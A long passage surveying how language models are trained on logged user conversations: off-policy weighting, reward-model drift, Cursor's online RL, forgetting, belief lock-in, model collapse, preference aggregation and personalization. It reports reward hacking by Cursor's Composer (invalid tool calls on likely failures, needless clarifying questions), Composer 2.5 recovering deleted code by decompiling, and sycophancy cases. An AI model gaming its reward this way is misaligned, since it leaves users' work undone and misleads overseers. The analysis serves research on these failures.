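Most language-model training uses a separate weight for each token, which *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes as standard practice. This avoids multiplying the ratios together, but *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that it corrects only the choice of each token. The text before each token still comes from the old model. If the new model would have asked which column holds the money, the log doesn't contain the conversation that would have followed, and reweighting the old tokens can't supply it.

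Another method uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. If every ratio is 1.05, a 10-token answer and a 100-token answer both get a weight of 1.05, although their true weights are 1.6 and 131.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, keep the whole-answer weight W but pass it through a curve. For answers that did better than average, the curve is

adjusted weight = W² × e^(3(1 − W))

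A weight of 1 stays at 1, a weight of 2 falls to 0.2, and weights of 131 and 0.006 both become almost zero. The method therefore keeps training stable largely by giving almost no weight to answers whose probability has changed a lot.

To test it, the researchers had models write large batches of solutions to maths problems, then trained on each batch in pieces, so that the later pieces came from an outdated version of the model. With eight pieces, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.0% on four maths tests, compared with 59.1% for the best rival method. The lead was only 1.5 points for a small Llama model, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tied with the best rival. Training stayed stable even with 64 pieces.

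Those solutions were at most a few dozen updates old, and a program had checked them. Last year's conversations are much staler, and a curve like this one would probably give most of them no weight. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor mainly kept the data fresh instead of correcting it. Its system can replace the model's weights halfway through an answer, so the later tokens come from a newer version.

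### Answers that users never saw

Reweighting the logs cannot recover reactions to answers that nobody received. If the old assistant never suggested a pivot table, even a million conversations contain no evidence about whether shop owners would have liked one. Swaminathan and Joachims describe logs as "biased", because they over-represent the answers the old system gave most often, and "incomplete". When the old system never tried some answers, one can easily construct cases in which learning stays below the best possible result however large the log grows. Companies therefore use A/B tests, which collect reactions to the new system's own answers.

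A company could fill the gaps by sometimes giving answers that its model ranks second best. Lawrence (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, explains that commercial translation services mostly avoid this because it means showing people worse translations. Learning is still possible without such exploration. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017) reports gains of up to 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation, though the feedback was simulated. Chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so their logs contain some variety, but mostly among answers the model was already likely to give.

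When logs contain many complaints and little praise, the choice of scoring scale can favor the wrong model. Suppose a developer scores each complaint as 1 and everything else as 0, then looks for the model with the lowest weighted total. A model that gives none of the logged answers gets a perfect score of 0, whatever it writes instead. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by shifting the scale so that a complaint scores 0 and its absence scores −1. The lowest total then goes to a model that repeats answers nobody complained about. In chat logs, though, many of those answers came before a dissatisfied user left without complaining.

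### How quickly a reward model ages

A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, but it learned to score from older answers and may score new ones incorrectly.

Nie and colleagues measured this for Meta's character chatbots. They trained a reward model at four points in late 2024, each time on all the annotators' comparisons collected by then, and tested each version on every batch. The table shows how often each version picked the answer that annotators preferred in stored conversations, where guessing would score 0.5.

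| Reward model trained up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model scored 0.725 on its own batch and 0.56 to 0.58 on the later ones, so it lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing within a month. In conversations that annotators had with the characters, its score fell from 0.608 to between 0.500 and 0.513, about chance level.

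The September model did no worse on December's data than on October's, so its accuracy dropped at once and then stayed level, and "ageing" may be the wrong word for this. The December model still predicted September's choices well, so tastes hadn't reversed. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. The models may also have done well on their own batches partly because the training and test comparisons shared annotators or characters.

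Whatever the cause, a developer who trains a chatbot for months against September's reward model would be relying on scores that barely distinguish better answers from worse ones. New comparisons fixed the problem each time.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor avoids much of this by collecting new reactions to every version. It first did so with Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that their training formula holds only for suggestions from the model being trained, so each update makes the existing data outdated.

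They illustrate the reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. The total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users mostly benefited from seeing fewer bad ones.

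In March 2026 the company described the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. Users are the hardest part of a coding session to simulate accurately, so Jackson and colleagues wanted to learn from real ones. The editor records what users do with the agent's work. The cycle outlined in the first section converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, then uses the rewards to train a new version. Engineers release it only if their tests, including CursorBench, show no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained.

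In Cursor's A/B test, users of the better-performing version kept 2.28% more edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. That version was also 10.3% faster, and some users may have complained less for that reason alone. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

A fast cycle also depends on fast feedback. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours at a time. Users will then react less often, but their reactions will be more informative because they will be judging a finished result. If a task takes longer than five hours, Cursor may have replaced the model before the user sees its work.

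#### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer exploited two loopholes in its reward. One involved tool calls, which the agent has to write in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

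The other loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits, and a question contained no edit that a user could reject. Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky changes. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected one −1 and a question 0. Asking then earns more on average whenever the user is less than 50% likely to keep the edit, even if the request is clear. The share of answers with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

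The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. A safe score of 0 was useful there because the engineers wanted the model to hold back, but a coding agent that holds back leaves the work undone.

#### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users notice when their work isn't done. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

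Their own examples support this only weakly. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the training program received no sign of the annoyance. The company noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code. It doesn't report how it discovered the broken calls.

Monitoring also works in simulations. While Cursor was training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, its monitoring tools detected that the model had recovered deleted code, in one case from a leftover cache file and in another by decompiling a program.

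Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but both loopholes existed because the reward didn't capture what users want. Real users can expose a hack that gets in their way, but they are much less likely to expose one they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or one they can't see, such as a hidden bug. Cursor is also reporting on its own product, and it can describe only the hacks it found.

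#### What happened to the logs

The same conversations later helped to train a different model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model built with SpaceXAI using trillions of tokens of Cursor data. The data were off-policy for Grok because other models had written the agents' side of those sessions. They could still be used to show how developers and agents work, but this differs from rewarding a model's own answers.

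An old copy of Cursor's code also got into Grok's training data by accident, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. A company that draws both its tests and its training data from its own records has to keep the two separate, or its pre-release tests become unreliable. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build.

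### Forgetting old skills

A model stores all its skills in the same weights, so training on this week's conversations can damage skills that this week's users didn't need. Researchers call this forgetting. Kongsilp's customer-service agent, for example, got worse at phone-company tasks while it was being trained on airline and shop tasks.

Frequent updates make a gradual decline harder to notice. Suppose each new version loses 0.1 percentage points on a test of 500 questions where the model scores about 70%. Chance typically moves such a score by about 2 points, so comparing each version with the previous one won't reveal the loss. At five hours per version, the model goes through 100 versions in three weeks and loses 10 points. A comparison with the version from three weeks earlier would show the loss clearly.

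*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) explains that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can also limit forgetting. In a product that keeps learning, the developer has to choose which version counts as the starting model. A penalty tied to the original model eventually discourages useful changes too, while one tied to the latest version allows unlimited drift in small steps. Nie and colleagues compromised by using a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints.

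They also mixed data from Llama's original fine-tuning into their own, and started training each version from the original Llama weights, so that damage in one version wouldn't necessarily carry over to the next. These steps didn't protect every skill. Version 7 scored 66.6 on the MBPP programming test, compared with 86.0 for the original Llama model.

Keeping old data worked better for the reward models. The December model, trained on all four batches, scored 0.742 on September's comparisons, slightly above the September model's 0.725. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to keeping their annotation guidelines almost unchanged. They don't report results for a model trained only on the newest batch, which would show how much the old data helped.

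### When users repeat the model's views

Users also change, more slowly, as they pick up opinions and phrases from an assistant and later use them in their own messages. If the company trains on those messages, the model relearns its own views, which now appear to have human support.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) warns of lock-in, in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and permanent while the alternatives disappear. In the paper's mathematical model, many users and one assistant try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to the assistant, which combines all the users' beliefs. The users treat its estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice and become more confident. The assistant then learns from their increased confidence.

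The group almost surely never settles on the truth if

number of users × assistant's trust in each user × users' trust in the assistant > 1

Trust here means the share of another party's stated confidence that someone accepts. Measurements add evidence at a steady rate, but above this threshold the loop multiplies confidence in every round, so errors in the earliest measurements outweigh later evidence. In simulations of the formula, beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9, below the threshold, and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1, above the threshold.

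With 100 users, trust of slightly more than 0.1 on each side is enough for lock-in. With millions of users, much less trust would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows. If the assistant averages its users' opinions, its trust in each user is 1 divided by the number of users, and the product equals the users' trust in the assistant. Lock-in then requires people to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves. The formula leaves out fact-checking and anything the assistant learns from sources other than its users.

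The researchers then used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people with views on four questions from a debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that summarised everyone's views. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the loop can operate through ordinary language. But the simulated people had been told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence, and a language model may change its stated view under influence more easily than a person would.

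#### What WildChat showed

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in about 838,000 WildChat conversations. They extracted the concepts users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. A group of messages counted as diverse if two randomly chosen concepts from it were usually far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

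Over the year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three points the researchers could study when the site switched to a new version of a model. At one of these switches, though, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant fall.

A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, date and language. All six measures fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

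Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might refuse more political questions or be better at coding, and either could change what people ask about without changing what they believe. The researchers also examined only what users wrote after a model changed, not whether those messages then changed the next model. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, and the researchers assume that other ChatGPT users behaved similarly.

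A company with its own chatbot could run a better test by giving randomly chosen users a version trained without recent conversations, then comparing the range of views in the two groups' messages over several months.

### When training on model-written text does harm

Conversation logs include the assistant's own writing. Training a model on text from earlier models can make it worse with each generation, an effect called model collapse. The user's messages aren't always written by a person either. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that model-written text has got into paid crowdworkers' annotations, and users can paste it into a chat just as easily.

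*Context Collapse* (2026) explains that when models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. If one good answer in 1,000 uses an unusual but valuable approach, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A model that exactly copies a sample without the approach will never use it, and neither will any model trained on that model's output. Each generation can lose more in this way, and later generations cannot recover it.

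#### What fresh human data prevents

Fresh human writing can restore what the model has lost. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round of training includes too little new human data. Adding to the old human data instead of replacing it with model output reduces the problem.

A theoretical analysis in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) supports this. It considers a simple case in which each generation fits a bell-shaped distribution to samples from the previous one. If model output fully replaces the real data, collapse is unavoidable and at first grows with the square of the number of generations. Keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes this behaviour.

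*Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% model-written data can stop a model from improving. This is consistent with the previous result, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. In the first section's formula for averaging votes, more data reduce the noise but leave the systematic error b unchanged. Similarly, a small share of flawed text can keep a model's error from falling below a certain level, which may be low enough not to matter. Human data can therefore prevent a steady decline without removing every effect of the model's own writing.

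#### Filtering the model's answers

Developers who learn from logs usually select answers rather than copying them all. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this kind of filtering in linear regression, a simple statistical model. It finds that retraining can improve a model in the short term when a knowledgeable judge, human or machine, filters the data, but only under certain conditions.

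Users' reactions are a weak basis for choosing what a model should learn. When Hancock and colleagues' chatbot learned to imitate its own replies, filtering them by apparent user satisfaction reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Kongsilp's models kept their gains for a year only when their lessons were selected using the true outcome.

*SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the known remedies rely on the developer controlling the training loop, knowing which model wrote the text, or having reliable labels. A company that trains on its own logs has an advantage over one that trains on web pages, because it controls the loop and its records show which messages its assistant wrote. It can leave those messages out, or train on them only when a test confirms that they are right. But the records don't show which of the users' messages a model wrote, and can't show which of their opinions came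 from one.

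## Combining people who want different things

People would want different answers even if they had written every message in a log themselves. The first section's formula for averaging votes gave each answer one true share of approval. But a 60% share can mean that most people mildly like the answer, or that six in ten love it and the rest can't use it. A company that trains one model on everyone's reactions has to settle such disagreements, and ordinary training does so through a voting rule implicit in its mathematics.

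### What one reward model learns

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice between two answers but isn't part of the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the person's identity. The reward model receives only the request and the answer, so its single score has to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

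A mathematical proof shows that standard Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The proof assumes that people compare randomly chosen pairs, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score independently of the others.

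Training stops changing an answer's score when its predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer with more total wins ends up with a higher score, whichever opponents it beat.

Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
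|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although most users prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares puts B's score about 0.31 above A's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of users prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the log hadn't contained C, A would have won by 60 to 40, even though the users' opinions would have been the same. The winner therefore depends on which answers happened to be in the log.

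#### Copies of the same answer

The winner also depends on how often each answer appears. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the theorem for answers with unequal frequencies. Suppose C makes up a share c of the answers, and A and B split the rest equally. B does 40 points better than A against C and 10 points worse than A against the rest, counting a comparison between two copies of the same answer as a tie. B therefore wins when 0.4c > 0.1(1 − c), or when C makes up more than 20% of the answers.

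Language models easily produce many wordings of one answer, and these can change which answer wins. With four versions of A, four of B and one of C, A wins. Adding two rewordings of C raises C's share of the answers to 27%, and B wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. Rewordings then share a weight, so adding more hardly changes the scores. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness, which affects the weights.

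#### When the conditions fail

Conversation logs meet none of the theorem's three conditions exactly. The deployed model chose which answers people saw, the number of reactions is limited, and a reward model uses the same weights to score every answer. Sharing weights in this way can make the outcome worse than a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with a restricted form can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), suitably reweighting the training loss can prevent this.

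The theorem also applies only to models trained on comparisons between answers. A model trained on single reactions, such as Meta's predictor of heart reactions, learns an average reaction rate. That average doesn't depend on what other answers an answer is compared with, but it still hides disagreement among users, and it depends on which users received each kind of answer.

### What a vote doesn't record

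A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 point of value from reading about it and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but 80% of customers would prefer an answer that leaves it out.

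Preference learning does rank answers by their average value if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and equally spread for each one. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because opinions about it differ much more than opinions about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that giving extreme preferences less weight is sometimes an advantage, since serving a small group with extreme wishes could be dangerous.

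Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value this can lose. They describe the reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. In their model, each real user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. At this β, if each user makes only one comparison, every training method has some population for which it achieves only about 39% of the best possible average value.

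These are worst cases, and real users may be much easier to satisfy. For large β, training on a standard reward model can do about twice as badly as the best method, Nash learning, even without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, its worst case grows exponentially with β. Nash learning looks for a model whose answers would get, on average, at least half the votes in head-to-head comparisons with those of any other model. In the example with three answers, it would choose A whether or not C was in the log.

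#### Detecting disagreement

A developer can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that people differ in ways the data doesn't record. In the dataset they used, some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the model wasn't told which standard each choice was based on. In one version of the model, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

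They then judged answers by the low end of the range, which penalises answers that some annotators would reject. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful behaviour, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The best version using the low end reduced this to 13.4%, but was 2 points less accurate at judging helpfulness. The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, and that may be easier to detect than the differing tastes of millions of users.

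### Whose reactions get counted

So far the example has assumed that every user has one vote. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 202,590 conversations. The median user had 60 conversations and the average was 162. The 530 users (42%) with at least 30 conversations spread over a year or more produced 78% of the conversations.

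Differences in how often people react can make this imbalance much worse. Suppose 20% of users have 500 conversations a year and react in 4% of them, while the other 80% have 30 conversations and react in 1%. The heavy users then supply 94% of the reactions.

#### Languages, professions and missing groups

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that people in different countries use the same product differently. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Health was the largest in India and Brazil, and current affairs came second in Nigeria. Work made up about a fifth of conversations across the four countries. A log mostly from one country would therefore contain few reactions to some of the answers that matter most in another.

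Filtering by language can remove some kinds of conversation more than others. Among Indian users, keeping only English conversations would remove 11.4% of those in which people asked for a task and 31.3% of those in which they shared feelings or reflections. These figures are rough because the language detector is unreliable for Hindi written in Latin letters. Most of the gap came from differences in topic.

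This sample has its own biases. The researchers recruited people who do small paid jobs online, two thirds of them men, and they warn that office workers would probably use AI more for work.

Company-run studies are larger but have gaps too. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* covers 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users aged 18 to 25 send 46% of messages, and people in computing and management are the most likely to use ChatGPT for work.

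#### What reweighting can repair

A developer can reduce the influence of heavy users by giving each person the same total weight. In the invented example, this raises the light users' share from 6% to about half. Their share stays below 80% because only 26% of them react even once in a year. Giving those who do react nearly four times as much weight raises the share to 80% but makes the result noisier. Of every 100 users, about 41 react, and after reweighting they provide about as much information as 31 equally weighted people.

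This weighting works only if light users who react want the same things as light users who don't. It can't recover the wishes of a group that left no reactions, such as people who gave up on the product or opted out of training. The developer also needs to know who belongs to which group. It may know a user's language and country but not their profession or income, which was the hidden difference in the Pell Grant example.

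The weights also need updating. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three. The share of conversations in which these users expressed themselves, instead of mainly seeking information or delegating a task, rose by 13.7 percentage points.

Even perfect weights don't change how training combines the votes. In the example, 60% and 40% were the true shares of users, and the winner still depended on C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral human preference, because the result depends on the sampling, the model of how people choose and the training loss.

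### Different answers for different users

The main response to these problems is personalization. If an assistant can tell the two groups in the example apart, it can give A to one and B to the other, so everyone gets their first choice without a vote.

#### Rewards based on a user's history

RLHI, the Meta project that trained a model on rewritten answers, also has a version that doesn't require users to complain about an answer. For this version, Jin and colleagues reused their short summaries of each user's tastes. Llama wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scored them using the user's summary. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. A control used the same requests and procedure but left the summary out of the scoring.

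The researchers ran the same test as for the rewrites on the last five conversations of each of 100 users. The table shows how often o3, given each user's earlier history, chose the new answer over ChatGPT's original.

| Training | Fits the user's tastes | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewards without the summary | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Rewards with the summary | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

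The summaries improved the fit with users' tastes by 8.3 points over the control. They accounted for only 3.4 points of the 18.8-point gain in the overall score, so most of that gain came from ordinary reward-model training. On Arena-Hard and the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2, the two trained models scored almost the same.

It is also unclear how much of the better fit was specific to each user. The models in the table didn't see the summary when they answered. Showing it to the trained model raised its fit by only 1.3 points and made it worse at following requests. The model may have picked up clues from the current conversation or learned tastes that most WildChat users share. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a formal tone and only 4.9% a casual one. Users were more divided on length, as 50% seemed to prefer full answers and 36% short ones. Judging each answer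 against a different user's history would show how much of the gain depended on the individual.

o3 stood in for the real users here too. The ten people in the human study preferred the model trained with summaries to the original Llama 74.0% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the control.

#### A learned code for each user

*COPE* (2026), by Cao, Yao and colleagues, describes a system that keeps learning about each user. It represents a person by ten "virtual tokens", lists of numbers that it places in front of every request. The tokens add about 20,000 numbers per user to a shared model with 1.7 billion weights.

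When a user gives feedback, training adjusts that user's tokens so the model better predicts the user's comments. Training also teaches the model to predict the user's score. When there is no feedback, the predicted score is the reward for improving answers. If a separate judge finds that the answer doesn't complete the task, the reward is 0.

Another language model simulated all 256 users and scored answers out of 10 against fixed checklists. Each user had hidden preferences in 17 areas, such as travel and music, and made 51 requests during training. The researchers varied how often users gave feedback, then tested the system on new tasks that involved preferences it had already encountered.

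| Method | Feedback on 25% of answers | On 50% | On 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Written profile, no training | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| Written profile, with training | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| COPE plus retrieved past conversations | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.36 |

COPE nearly doubled the original score, but training with a written profile came within 0.05 to 0.22 points of COPE's score. The user can also read and correct a written profile. Retrieving relevant past conversations helped COPE more than the learned tokens did, which suggests the tokens missed a good deal of what was in the history.

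The predicted scores were only moderately reliable. Cao and colleagues examined 423 pairs of answers that the simulated user had scored differently. The model's predictions ranked 207 pairs correctly and 78 wrongly, and gave equal scores to the other 138. One human annotator, who could see the simulated users' preferences, also compared COPE's answers with those of the trained written-profile method. The annotator chose COPE's answer in 120 of 204 cases and the other method's in 36, with 48 ties. This makes it less likely that COPE had merely learned to produce answers that the simulator scores highly, but the experiment doesn't show that real users would be more satisfied.

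Real users would also give less feedback than the simulated ones. If 20 people each received 51 answers and gave hearts at the same rate as Meta's users, they would give one heart in total. Written reactions are more common than hearts, but few contain both the detailed comment and the score that the simulated feedback had.

#### What personalization costs

Personalization brings back the problem that pooling was meant to solve, which is that one person produces little data. Suppose a user's approval of some kind of answer differs from the average user's by d. A perfectly accurate pooled estimate is then wrong by d for this person. An estimate from the person's own n reactions has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is again the standard deviation of a single vote. The personal estimate is better only when

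n > (σ/d)²

With σ at 0.5, improving on the average takes more than 25 reactions for a difference of 10 percentage points, and more than 100 for a difference of 5 points. The median user in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample had 60 conversations. If one in six contained a usable reaction, that user would have ten, enough to improve on the average only for differences above 16 points. Those ten reactions would also be spread over many kinds of request. COPE reduces this problem by sharing most of its weights among all users, and RLHI does so by training a single model on everyone's summaries.

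The other drawback of personal rewards is that a model may learn to agree with each user. Pooled training combines feedback from a person who rewards flattery or holds a false belief with feedback from many others, while a personal reward trains the model to win that person's approval. Williams and colleagues' simulated assistant had already learned to behave harmfully only with the users who rewarded it, and OpenAI saw ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

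COPE's completeness check offers little protection against sycophancy, because an answer can complete a task and still confirm a user's mistake. RLHI's reward model also scores general quality, which may help more. Neither project reports a test of sycophancy. A developer could limit the risk by personalizing only length, tone and level of detail, and applying the same standard of accuracy to every user's answers. The shop owner may prefer a short explanation of SUMIF, but the total still has to include the rows marked "Mar".

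### Choosing the rule openly

Some questions still need a shared answer, such as which requests an assistant should refuse or how it should treat a political dispute. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect, what kind, and how to combine it. Training always combines feedback by some rule, so developers can't avoid choosing one by leaving it to the software.

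In the three-answer example, the result depends on which rule is chosen. A Borda count picks B, which no user ranks last. Halpern and colleagues explain that this rule favours answers most people find acceptable, and that critics think it rewards blandness. Head-to-head majority voting picks A, which 40% of users like least. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a model that reflects groups in proportion to their size, which here would mean giving A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. Each result is defensible, but people who object to it can challenge the rule behind it only if the developer has stated that rule.

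Every rule has drawbacks, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites two classic theorems about them. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable requirements. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any rule that always picks a single winner, lets every option win in some case and doesn't simply follow one person. In the example, if just over a third of A's supporters falsely ranked B last, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

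Some rules also need more data from each person. Suppose users split evenly between two answers. They may all be nearly indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues point out that these cases can't be distinguished with only one comparison per person. A developer who wants to avoid answers that one camp hates has to know which case it is. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that identifying hidden groups requires people to rank at least three answers.

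Both approaches connect several judgments to the same person. A company's logs often contain these links, because one account produces many reactions. Removing user identifiers before pooling protects users' privacy, but it also destroys the links and makes it harder to see that users disagree.

A developer also has to decide which disagreements to settle by vote. The right tone depends on what users prefer, but if they disagree about whether a formula works, some of them are wrong. Neither a better voting rule nor an answer tailored to each user will make a broken formula produce the correct total.

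## Whether pooled experience can give a model new abilities

Whether pooled conversations can give a model new abilities depends on what counts as new. Running a formula shows whether it works, but someone has to come up with a working formula first.

Training the assistant to offer SUMIF sooner only draws out a skill it already has. Suppose instead that the shop owner finds out why the total was too low, and tells the assistant that their brand of till writes some months as "Mar" and others as "March". No manual mentions this. A model trained on that message could warn other users with the same till. Discovering something that no user knew, such as a better way of detecting faulty till records, would be harder still.

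Most of the gains described so far, including the few per cent that Cursor measured with Composer, could come from drawing out skills the models already had. The larger gains that people hope for from pooling depend on passing on knowledge and making discoveries.

### One model that learns every job

The best-known argument for large gains comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that language models can't replace employees mainly because they don't improve with practice. His human editors got better by noticing what his audience liked, while a model loses his corrections when the session ends. He compares giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student notes on what went wrong. He argues that no set of notes would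 let a beginner play well on the first try.

Patel thinks models will become far more valuable once they can learn on the job, because copies of a model could "amalgamate their learnings". One model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He writes that it might quickly become a superintelligence without further progress in algorithms.

The argument assumes that models can already learn well from experience on the job. Patel saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn office work on the job as well as a person does. Pooling experience from many workplaces would multiply the benefits of such learning, but it wouldn't necessarily make a model better at it.

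In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes one way of combining the lessons, which he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would combine it in batches. But Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand consultant agents would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. He adds that earlier sources of data, including people's use of chatbots, have given no company a lasting lead.

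His *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, puts more weight on the advantages. Patel imagines a model that changes every day in response to millions of work sessions. The company with the best model would attract the most demanding work and the most feedback, which would improve its model further. Companies would also hurry to release their strongest models, since a model that only employees use can't learn from the public. He points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it.

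Some of these predictions fit Patel's earlier doubt. A customer who has spent months teaching a model about their business would lose that work by switching to a competitor, even if the millionth customer taught the shared model nothing. The prediction that a lead will keep growing is harder to reconcile with diminishing returns, because it requires extra users to keep improving the shared model. Patel also concedes that combining what many users' copies have learned may be harder than updating one user's copy, though he expects researchers to manage it.

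### When more conversations stop helping

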